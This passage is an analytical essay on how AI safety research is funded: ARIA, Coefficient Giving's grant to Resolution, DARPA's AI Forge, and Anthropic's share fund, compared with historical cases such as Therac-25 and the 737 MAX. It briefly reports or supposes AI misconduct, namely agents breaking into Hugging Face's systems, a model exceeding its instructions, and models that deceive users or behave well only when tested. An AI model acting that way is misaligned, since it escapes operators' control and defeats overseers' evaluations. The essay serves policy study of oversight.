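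ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, has changed the direction of its Safeguarded AI programme since it began in 2024. The original plan was a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only with mathematical evidence that the action was safe enough. For example, an AI that managed a power grid might have to prove that a proposed change would raise the risk of a blackout by no more than a stated amount, compared with doing nothing. ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit to develop the machine learning this needed, but cancelled that part of the programme.

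In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, programme director Nora Ammann gives two reasons why ARIA moved the £18 million into general tools for proof. AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, and countries had become less likely to agree in time to require gatekeepers. The current call, on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, asks for "security-critical software components whose key security properties are backed by machine-checked proofs". Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group tries to break what they build.

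ARIA's new call asks for work close to what DARPA funded in its helicopter programme, HACMS. Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS, now runs ARIA. The work protects people from faulty software, including software written by a misaligned AI. It does much less to stop an AI from pursuing the wrong goal in a task that nobody can specify precisely. ARIA's original plan had the same limit, but it would have restricted what AI systems could do, whereas the new call mostly concerns what they produce.

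Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, made the largest single grant in the table to Resolution, a non-profit established in June 2026. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution says that $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on its hiring and its need for computing power. It promises progress towards "higher-confidence alignment" or evidence "showing why alignment is hard". A company selling AI has little reason to pay for evidence that its product cannot be made safe. Resolution plans to use AI to speed up mathematical theory and careful experiments, and it plans no large training runs.

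Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called the $160M grant to Resolution "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The grant was confirmed only six weeks after the first conversation, whereas the Alignment Project assessed its applicants in two rounds. Speed matters if powerful AI arrives within a few years, as Resolution expects. But the grant is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project, and for now Resolution has no other funder.

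A smaller call funds research on how AI agents belonging to different owners behave when they interact, a problem no single company can fix. Google DeepMind announced it in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) with Google's charitable arm, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation. The funders ask for realistic test environments, a science of how groups of agents behave, stronger systems for identity and reputation, and ways to monitor agents already in use. Awards run up to $1 million, so $10 million would fund ten projects of the maximum size.

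The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* selects projects partly on whether a "market, coordination, or incentive failure" makes companies unlikely to solve the problem. Applicants must therefore explain why nobody else would pay for the work, which few earlier sponsors in computing seem to have asked.

### Defence agencies

DARPA makes a similar argument for *AI Forge* (2026), its largest current effort on these questions. It says industry has underfunded the programme's 15 challenges because they "lack immediate commercial payoff". DARPA runs the programme with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NSF groups the challenges under interpretability (making AI behaviour understandable to people), control, and robustness against deliberate attack.

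Several of DARPA's challenges are alignment problems, though they are not labelled that way. DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent". It wants models that recognise the limits of their competence and act on them, "stopping to ask for guidance or clarification" when the stakes are high. It also wants evaluations that predict how an agent will behave in use, since a capable agent may learn to recognise a test. In another challenge, it asks for secure sandboxes that confine an agent to permitted actions and data, in case the agent is not trustworthy. DARPA specifies that an agent working across classification levels must not leak information between them, which is the problem Bell and LaPadula worked on for the Air Force in the 1970s.

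Eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies agreed on the challenges in DARPA's list at a workshop in January 2026. The companies are well placed to know which problems they have neglected. They also had a chance to steer public money away from topics they did not want studied, though nothing suggests they did.

DARPA's funding for AI Forge looks modest for the programme's aims. *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, describes projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more that last up to a year, with several awards annually. DARPA expects to limit key researchers to American citizens and permanent residents, and wants members of the programme to share the results, preferably as open-source software. The first funding cycle has closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. GovSignals' *About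 AI Forge* lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects, so it is too early to judge the programme.

A smaller DARPA programme, CLARA, revives an idea from MYCIN, the medical adviser that could display its rules. Grosof (2026), in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, defines assurance as "verifiability with strong explainability". Researchers must combine machine learning with logical rules so that the system can automatically prove each conclusion, and a person can expand the proof a few steps at a time. The result must make no more errors than the best existing system, so researchers cannot sacrifice accuracy for clarity. One of Grosof's examples is a rule, built into the model, against targeting anything too close to a school bus. Each award is capped at $2 million, according to a procurement listing under the same title (SamSearch,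 2026).

Through *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (AIQ), DARPA seeks mathematics that could guarantee a model's capabilities, including "when they will or will not manifest, and why". In *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025), the software company Kitware reports a $3.7 million contract to test the methods. DARPA also funds autonomy itself. In *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)*, it solicits a "scalable, adaptive, and resilient collective" of AI agents that can carry out long missions. Better guarantees make such systems easier to field, so defence spending on assurance and on autonomy can support each other.

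### A dataset of money and attention

A public dataset released in July 2026 is an attempt to measure the whole field. It contains 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, such as grants, publications and the founding of organisations. Each has a date, an actor, a source and a rating of how confident the compiler was in it. The compiler separately used keyword searches to count preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The main finding is that funding and research attention rarely rise and fall together.

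The strongest support comes from totals for the whole field. The number of safety preprints, counting each paper once, rose from 351 in 2021 to 2,191 in 2024 and 3,813 in 2025, while Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety fell from about $82 million in 2021 to about $28 million in 2024. But the 2024 spending figure uses a different counting method, and Open Philanthropy itself reports about $50 million. Papers also appear years after the grants that paid for them, so a year-by-year comparison would miss some of the effect of funding even if funding had caused every paper.

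The dataset records only $1.04 million in itemised grants for interpretability, but its compiler found about 37 times as many interpretability papers as that sum would buy at the field's average rate. The calculation excludes venture capital and what companies spend on their own interpretability teams. The start-up Goodfire raised $50 million for interpretability in one round. Adding that sum would make interpretability's funding about 49 times larger, and the area would then have slightly fewer papers than its funding predicts. The 37-fold gap therefore mostly reflects which money the dataset leaves out.

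Preprints on preference training rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, but the dataset has no itemised grants for this work because companies were paying for it. The counts depend heavily on the search terms. The total fell severalfold when the compiler dropped the bare word "interpretability", which had matched much general machine learning work.

The compiler also claims that government money overtook philanthropy in about 2023. Over the whole period, philanthropy is still ahead, with itemised grants of $415 million, against $339 million from governments and $9 million from a corporate fund. The claim is more plausible for the years since 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others set up AI institutes, but it largely compares announced government budgets with grants that donors actually made. Those budgets, some spread over four or five years, make up about three quarters of the government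 total. The British entry also appears to count the entire Alignment Project as government money, including what companies and charities gave.

The dataset ends a month before Coefficient's grant to Resolution, which could be worth almost half of all the government money recorded since 2005. Governments have become major sponsors, but it's unclear from the available records which group now gives more.

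Investors form a separate category because they expect a return. The dataset lists about $268 million in venture capital for five start-ups. Goodfire received $50 million. The rest, about four fifths, went to Protect AI, HiddenLayer, Gray Swan and Lakera, whose main business is protecting AI systems from attackers, a service customers already pay for.

### Gifts of AI company shares

Much larger sums may come from people who own shares in AI companies. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* gives a valuation of $1.5 trillion and reports that the seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity.

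A month earlier, Anthropic had announced a Public Benefit Fund, subject to its stockholders' approval. The fund would start with 5% of the company's shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing valuation. The board could add another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. One thousandth of the initial stake would be enough to fund the Alignment Project twice.

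Employees can pledge shares too, and Anthropic matches their pledges. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports a three-to-one match for early staff, so an employee who pledged $1 million in shares could direct $4 million to charity. Anthropic told reporters that its public benefit fund, the founders' pledges and the employee scheme would together dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to the public good (Associated Press, *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*, 2026).

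Anthropic has not reserved any of the fund for alignment research. Its examples of uses are large donations to non-profits, payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. It said that its own safety research would stay inside the company. The founders' pledge to give away 80% does not commit them to a cause. Founders and employees who care about AI risk will probably give some of the money to alignment, as Resolution hopes, but nobody can yet say how much.

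The fund would not be independent either, because it is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, a form Anthropic chose for flexibility. The shares cannot pay for lobbying or political donations. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that, as of 21 October, Anthropic had not said who would oversee the fund or receive its money.

A non-profit foundation owns 26% of OpenAI and can appoint its board. Olson values the stake at about $130 billion.

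### Scrutiny that depends on the share price

Outside investigators already rely on philanthropy. Two outside organisations were brought in to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of them, Redwood Research, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Berger expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Stan worries that independent scrutiny will become "a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

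Suppose a foundation holds $10 billion in an AI company's shares and gives away 5% of their value each year, or $500 million. An evaluator it funds discovers that the company's newest model deceives its users. The shares fall by 20%, which reduces the foundation's annual giving by $100 million. The evaluator may then lose its grant, even though it did what the foundation wanted.

One danger in this example is that an evaluator might soften a finding to protect its funder. That is hard to detect, and there is no direct evidence of it here. The other is that the money could disappear in a crash even if everybody is honest, as happened with the FTX Future Fund, a charity built on a cryptocurrency fortune. The fund pledged about $160 million when it launched in 2022. The July dataset includes only $18.7 million in named grants for AI safety before the FTX exchange collapsed that November, and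 some recipients had to return money.

Fortune reported that Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price within a week of the listing and stood about 45% above it by 4 December. At the later price, the proposed 5% stake would be worth about $109 billion.

Funding that rises and falls with AI companies' share prices has some advantages. Donors have most to give when the companies are growing fastest, which is probably when the world most needs outside checks. If valuations fall because AI turns out to be less powerful than investors thought, less scrutiny may be enough. But if share prices crashed after a serious accident, funding for investigators would fall as demand for them rose.

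Present funding is less exposed than Stan's phrase suggests. Coefficient's main donor so far, Good Ventures, gives away a fortune that came largely from Facebook, so the worry is mostly about future funding.

### Four partial answers

An endowment would break the link most directly. Donors could sell their shares, put the proceeds into a broad mix of investments and let a charity spend a fixed percentage each year. An endowment of $720 million, less than 1% of the proposed Anthropic stake, could match the Alignment Project's total funding every year by spending 5%. But selling a large holding can push the price down, and founders may prefer to keep shares they expect to rise. The Public Benefit Fund is designed to keep the link, since its stake grows with the company's value. An endowment also needs trustees, and donors who choose loyal ones will keep much of their influence.

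Pooled funds depend less on any one sponsor. If OpenAI had withdrawn from the Alignment Project, about four fifths of the money would have remained. The AI Safety Fund combines over $10 million from AI developers and philanthropies, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The research non-profit FAR.AI also reported support from several funders in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

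Pooling money from several sponsors helps less when their wealth comes from the same source. Three of the five partners in the multi-agent call are Google DeepMind, Google's charity and Schmidt Sciences, which a former Google chief executive co-founded.

Government review can separate the people who supply the money from those who choose the projects. UK AISI used expert reviewers and a moderation board, and OpenAI says its grant does not influence the selection process. This seems the best existing arrangement for research that might embarrass a donor. But governments have their own interests. ARIA dropped its plan for gatekeepers partly for political reasons, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that officials may punish a company for its safety terms.

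Evaluators need access to produce findings as well as the right to publish them. Anthropic said on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff of the non-profit evaluator METR access similar to its employees', and compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

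OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These terms would have made it harder for AECL to tell one hospital, as it did, that no other Therac-25 patient had suffered a similar injury. But they still depend on the companies' consent. No law requires Anthropic to keep METR's staff in its offices, and a right to publish is of little use to an evaluator that cannot pay its researchers. Goodfire also has investors who expect a return and would want it to have customers like OpenAI.

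## What the cases share, and which alignment properties the present funders favour

Most of the protections in the eight cases depended on who paid for them, as an evaluator's work does. The table compares the cases. In the third column, "loss" means the harm that would follow if the protection failed. It often fell on somebody other than the sponsor.

| Case | Sponsor | Who bore the loss | Requirement | Property obtained | When the money or market changed |
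|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet protocols | DARPA | Forces that lost contact | Keep communicating when networks fail | Robustness, with almost no accounting | Commercial providers could not easily add billing or proof of the sender |
| Secure computers | US Defense Department; later Australia's government (seL4) | The department, through leaks and duplicate computers | No read up, no write down; a proved kernel | Confidentiality, sometimes with proof | Few buyers paid for the top ratings; seL4 found new sponsors |
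| Flight computers | NASA (SIFT); Boeing (737 MAX) | Future passengers; 346 people on the MAX, then Boeing | Roughly a one-in-a-billion risk of failure; no simulator training | Voting among processors; reliance on one sensor | After two crashes, Boeing made MCAS compare both of the aircraft's sensors, and pilots had to train in a simulator |
| Control of weapons | White House and Congress (nuclear locks); US Army (Patriot) | Anyone near a stolen bomb; troops under attack and friendly aircrew | A code to arm the weapon; fast interception | Control by senior commanders; a veto that crews seldom used | Locks spread slowly where services resisted; Patriot met few missiles in 2003 and shot down two friendly aircraft |
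| Medical advice | National Institutes of Health | Patients, and the doctors responsible for them | Explain the advice (the researchers' own idea) | Explanations for the doctor | Medical money ended after three years; defence money continued the research |
| Treatment machines | AECL (Therac-25); the charity JDRF (insulin) | Patients | None from outside for the software; begin with a pump that can only withhold insulin | Missing interlocks; automatic suspension and a manual mode | AECL added hardware protection after six accidents; manufacturers adopted automated insulin delivery |
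| Company proofs | Intel, Microsoft, Amazon | Mostly the companies | Correct arithmetic, driver rules, permission checks | Proof of narrow properties | Intel reused its proofs; Microsoft accepted a weaker check that worked better |
| Preference training | OpenAI and DeepMind | Users and the people they deal with | Answers that people prefer | Following instructions | Users' clicks entered the training, and GPT-4o became sycophantic |

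### Four patterns and their best counterexamples

The cases suggest four patterns. The same cases can't also prove them, but we can look for the case that fits each pattern worst.

Sponsors mostly paid for protection against losses they expected to bear themselves. The Air Force wanted secure shared computers because it was paying for duplicates, and Intel brought formal proof in-house after the Pentium error. The Therac-25's overdoses harmed patients rather than AECL, which denied the fault for months. SIFT is the best counterexample. NASA had no airliners to lose, yet it held its contractor to a standard too strict for any test to confirm. A public agency can act to prevent other people's losses if that is its job. Boeing lost billions over the MAX, but it had not expected those losses. It had let MCAS rely on one of the aircraft's two sensors because its analysis assumed that pilots would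 cope.

For *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) read public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and recorded which of 24 AI risks each one acknowledged. A panel of 272 experts had already judged how vulnerable each sector was to each risk and which kinds of company were most responsible for addressing it. Companies in more vulnerable sectors were more likely to acknowledge a risk, but companies more responsible for addressing it were not. This gives only modest support to the pattern in the eight cases, since mentioning a risk takes much less effort than preventing it, and most companies in sectors rated "extremely vulnerable" to a risk did not mention it. An Australian bank sponsored the study and reviewed its design but, according to the researchers, did not influence the results.

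Proof has lasted where the specification was narrow and the buyer was steady. Intel's verification of its arithmetic met both conditions. Honeywell and Digital tried to satisfy a demanding security standard for government customers, who then bought other products. The seL4 kernel is the exception. Its specification covers everything it does, yet the kernel outlasted its main public funding, probably because a small kernel is useful in many products, so several modest sponsors could replace a large one.

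Properties built for one sponsor's work tend to transfer badly. Banks had little use for ratings designed for classified files. A programming error that only blew fuses on the Therac-20 killed patients on the Therac-25, which lacked the older machine's interlocks. The Internet is a counterexample in one respect, because a network that keeps working through failures suits a university as well as an army. But civilian providers also inherited a design without the protections DARPA had not needed, and they still cannot prove who sent a packet. Omissions transfer worse than unnecessary protections, because a new user can often ignore a protection but adding a missing one later is expensive.

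Finally, human control usually goes to the person the sponsor chooses. Kennedy's locks moved control of a bomb from the crew to the commanders who held the codes, and MYCIN explained its advice to the doctor rather than the patient. The best exception is the repaired 737 MAX, which shows that a regulator can give control to somebody the sponsor overlooked. Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manual. After 346 deaths, the FAA approved the aircraft's return only with a version of MCAS that the pilot could always overpower.

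### What published safety research covers

If sponsors pay to avoid their own losses, we would expect AI companies to study the failures that their customers notice. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) provides the best early evidence. Delaney, Guest and Williams, of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. Improving human feedback, which includes preference training, accounted for 39% of the papers, and interpretability for 24%. They found no papers on safe interaction among AI systems or on "control", meaning ways to keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned.

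They then asked whether work on each topic would improve a company's reputation, help it satisfy regulators or make its products more useful. On that basis, they expected companies to do more work on control and honesty but to keep neglecting multi-agent safety, systems that are safe by design, and "model organisms", which are simple models that researchers deliberately make deceptive to study them.

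This forecast has held up fairly well. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a loss-of-control team at Google DeepMind, and OpenAI's tests for deception helped stop a release in September 2026. Multi-agent research still relies on outside help, including the funding call that Google DeepMind shares with charities and a government agency.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, came closer to testing a sponsor's effect by comparing five companies with six American universities. Their sample of 9,439 papers on generative AI, up to March 2025, included 1,178 on safety and reliability. They searched titles and abstracts for particular risks and credited each institution in proportion to its share of the authors.

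In proportion to their total output, companies published about twice as much as universities on accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors, but only about a third as much as universities on misinformation. Paying customers complain about errors, while misinformation mostly harms other people. The numbers are small, with 24 company papers on accuracy and 8 on misinformation. Companies also published very little on bias, leaving it to universities.

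Commercial funding cannot explain every gap. The category covering flattery, persuasion and addiction included 6 company papers and 16 university papers, a similar share of each group's output. None of these papers dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with chatbots.

A newer and broader count supports the same conclusion. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 papers that ten major conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 72% concerned interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities and biological risk together accounted for 28 papers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) includes assessing the risk of losing control of AI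 among its international priorities, but Silva found only two papers on control.

Silva also found that 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of papers on AI ethics. Part of this gap exists because Silva counted most research on social bias as ethics. Anyone can submit to these conferences, so company incentives are unlikely to be the only reason authors neglected control and deception.

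Paper counts can also miss company research. Companies may withhold work that would help competitors or attackers, and they publish many of their results only on their own websites. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) reported that the safety share of Anthropic's posts had fallen, but a commenter pointed out that the count had missed a separate site for Anthropic's alignment work. A commenter on *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* thought that research outside the companies had probably contributed more to safety in total. The counts are therefore more useful for finding neglected topics than for ranking companies.

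### Who will pay for each property

Companies will almost certainly keep paying for instruction-following from their product budgets, because customers notice when a model misreads a request. They are less likely to pay for the kind of help that users would endorse later, because a user who enjoys depending on a chatbot has no reason to complain about deskilling or addiction. *Brainrot* (2026) cites a survey which found that value alignment at large companies has three aims: helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. The paper argues that deskilling and addiction are overlooked.

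Companies will also pay to make their models resist misuse, though most of the victims would be strangers. A model that helped somebody build a weapon would damage its maker's reputation and invite regulation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published policies on severe risks, and the policies METR first studied all set thresholds for dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Governments also fear such misuse, and investors have funded start-ups that defend AI systems against attackers. I expect funding to prevent spectacular misuse to last. Work against persuasion and small-scale fraud will probably get less, because it is hard to trace a victim's loss to a particular model.

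The operator is the business or agency that deploys a model, such as a bank that uses one to answer customers. Operators pay large sums, and an agent that exceeds its instructions can damage their files or accounts. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it exceeded its instructions, and DARPA wants models that stop and ask for guidance. Funding for obedience to the operator is therefore nearly as secure as funding for following instructions. Funding for limits on what the operator may order is much less secure. When Anthropic insisted on two such limits, the Pentagon stopped buying from it.

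Hidden deception is harder to forecast because it covers two different problems. An agent that reports a failed task as finished will annoy a customer within days, so companies will pay to prevent that. A model might also behave well whenever it detects a test and pursue something else months later, but until then it would sell as well as an honest model. Companies even have some reason not to study this second problem. Delaney and colleagues explained that research on deliberately deceptive models could alarm the public, encourage new regulation and make a company look negligent if it later sold a product with the same fault.

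Charities and governments will therefore probably have to pay for much of the work on long-term deception, as Coefficient Giving is doing with Resolution. I am only moderately confident of this, because a few wealthy donors or one frightening incident could change the funding quickly. Money may also go to methods that find deception without removing it. Panelists for Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) questioned interpretability and the monitoring of models' written reasoning because "detection is not prevention."

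Provable guarantees for the software around a model will attract funding. Companies already pay for proofs about permission checks, and ARIA and DARPA are funding tools that make such proofs easier. The specifications are narrow, and the buyers need the software for years. Proof that a model will pursue the right goals has neither advantage. Nobody can yet write the specification, and ARIA has dropped its gatekeeper plan. Guarantees about a model's goals will probably depend on charities and public research agencies for some time.

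Safe interaction among many AI systems resembles the problem of forged Internet addresses, because a company that makes its agents behave well towards other people's agents may mostly benefit others. If two companies' agents start a market crash between them, it may be impossible to say whose fault it was. Among the 100 largest companies that Saeri and colleagues studied, only one acknowledged multi-agent risks. A company will pay to coordinate its own agents, and a payment network might pay for rules that protect its transactions. Public and charitable funders will probably have to pay for the rest until an expensive accident is clearly someone's fault.

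People who are neither users nor customers, such as a job applicant whom a model rejects or the other party in a quarrel that a chatbot inflames, have the weakest position because they buy nothing and often don't know that AI was involved. Discrimination is an important exception. Of the 13 general-purpose AI developers among the 100 largest companies, 11 acknowledged it as a risk, while only 2 acknowledged misalignment. These figures exclude OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed when Saeri and colleagues drew their sample. Laws against discrimination probably explain much of the attention it receives, since they make companies liable for harm to strangers. Bystanders also benefit when companies prevent catastrophic misuse. For less visible harms that no law covers, I am fairly confident that voluntary funding will stay small and that universities and charities will do most of the research.

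### Why AI may not follow the earlier cases

AI companies may fear for themselves in a way that AECL did not, because their developers would be among the victims if a model escaped human control. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 while warning of existential threats from AI. The newsletter is not a neutral source, since its publisher, the Center for AI Safety, had organised a statement against the company the day before. But its complaint points to a difficulty, which is that a company that slows down bears all the lost sales itself, shares the benefit with everyone, and may only let a rival build the same system first. A company that fears for itself therefore has more reason to support rules that bind every developer than to stop alone.

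Many researchers also chose these companies because they worried about AI. Delaney and colleagues noted that concern about large-scale risks was an important motive for founding all three companies they studied. They left such values out of their forecast because they could not tell which research topics the values would favour, and they thought profit might matter more as the stakes grew. Anthropic had nevertheless published most of the companies' interpretability papers, which commercial incentives alone did not seem to explain. This is the best reason to expect more work on deception than the funding patterns imply. Strauss and colleagues view the same influence less favourably, arguing that concern about extinction, together with commercial incentives, drew research towards the model itself and away from the harm that products were already causing.

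A single general model can serve a ministry, a hospital and a teenager, so if one demanding customer pays for honesty, every other customer may get it. Intel's proofs, by contrast, did nothing for a bank's ledger. Logins and access controls spread in a similar way after the Pentagon insisted on them, although manufacturers might have added them anyway. However, companies sell different versions of their models, and Strauss and colleagues note that businesses which connect to a model directly may not get all the safeguards in the public chatbot. A company that trained its main model to suit its largest buyer could also spread a weakness to its other customers.

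AI may also make proofs easier to produce. A steady buyer would then matter less than it used to, because an AI could redo the proofs whenever the product changed. But people would still have to specify what to prove, and could get it wrong, as Intel's engineers sometimes did. Easier proof is likely to widen the gap between properties that people can state exactly and those they can't.

### Remedies

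Regulation works best when an inspector can check the requirement and the company does not decide how serious the danger is. The rule that led to the Boeing 777's elaborate flight computers did not help the MAX, because Boeing had classified MCAS as less hazardous. AI companies have similar freedom under their own safety frameworks, which the Future of Life Institute described as having "weak teeth". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Senate Bill 53 now add some outside requirements.

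Disclosure is a cheaper form of regulation. Saeri and colleagues cite a study which found that British companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to their European peers after they had to start publishing them. They suggest asking every company to report on a standard set of AI risks, plus those that match its sector and role. This could help with discrimination or privacy, where outsiders can compare a company's claims with its conduct, but it would do little against deception that the company has not detected.

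A regulator could instead require companies to devote a minimum share of their computing to safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks where that computing should come from. In Gan's reference case, a company uses 50% of its computing to make models more capable, 5% for safety and 45% to serve customers. Taking more from customers reduces their service immediately. Taking it from capability research delays both better models and the day when the research chips become free to serve customers.

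Slowing research is cheaper if customers would get less than about 63.5% of the computing after that day. It is also cheaper if research already takes a large enough share, because a small cut then causes little delay. In one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of computing costs were for purposes other than serving paying customers, which would favour slowing research in either case.

In Gan's model, moving some computing from customers to safety early on reduces the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14%, but this result depends on its assumptions, including the initial 25%. An inspector would also struggle to tell safety research from work that makes AI models more capable, since preference training made them both safer and more capable.

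Liability makes companies bear the losses they cause other people, which the first pattern seems to call for. Eight state attorneys general have already sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, and AI companies also face lawsuits over loss of control. Liability suits harms with an identifiable victim and culprit. It is weak against accidents among many companies' agents, and useless after a catastrophe too large for any company to compensate. It can also penalize a company for looking for faults in its own systems, since records of a known fault help the people who sue. Strauss and colleagues therefore propose legal protection for companies that share data with outside researchers.

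Purchasing rules can work faster than legislation because the buyer only has to refuse delivery. The Pentagon's C2 policy succeeded this way, but the requirements for higher ratings failed because officials kept waiving them. A health service or a group of banks could likewise demand independent tests for deception, and if the model is general-purpose, other customers might benefit too. But buyers write rules to protect themselves. The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" was also a purchasing rule, and it was meant to remove limits that protected other people.

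Independent endowments are well suited to funding research on properties that nobody wants to buy, especially resistance to long-term deception and safe interaction among agents. They could also pay for independent evidence about models. An official at a non-profit, interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), complained that much of the existing evidence comes from companies with "business incentives" to make their models look extremely robust.

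Outside researchers need access to data as well as funding. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) warns that the industry that might face regulation also controls the data needed to study its products. Strauss and colleagues suggest giving academics limited samples of usage records, giving accredited auditors more, and letting regulators demand the rest.

An endowment also cannot make a company adopt the findings of the researchers it funds. JDRF's simulator sped up work on the artificial pancreas because the FDA accepted its results in place of animal trials.
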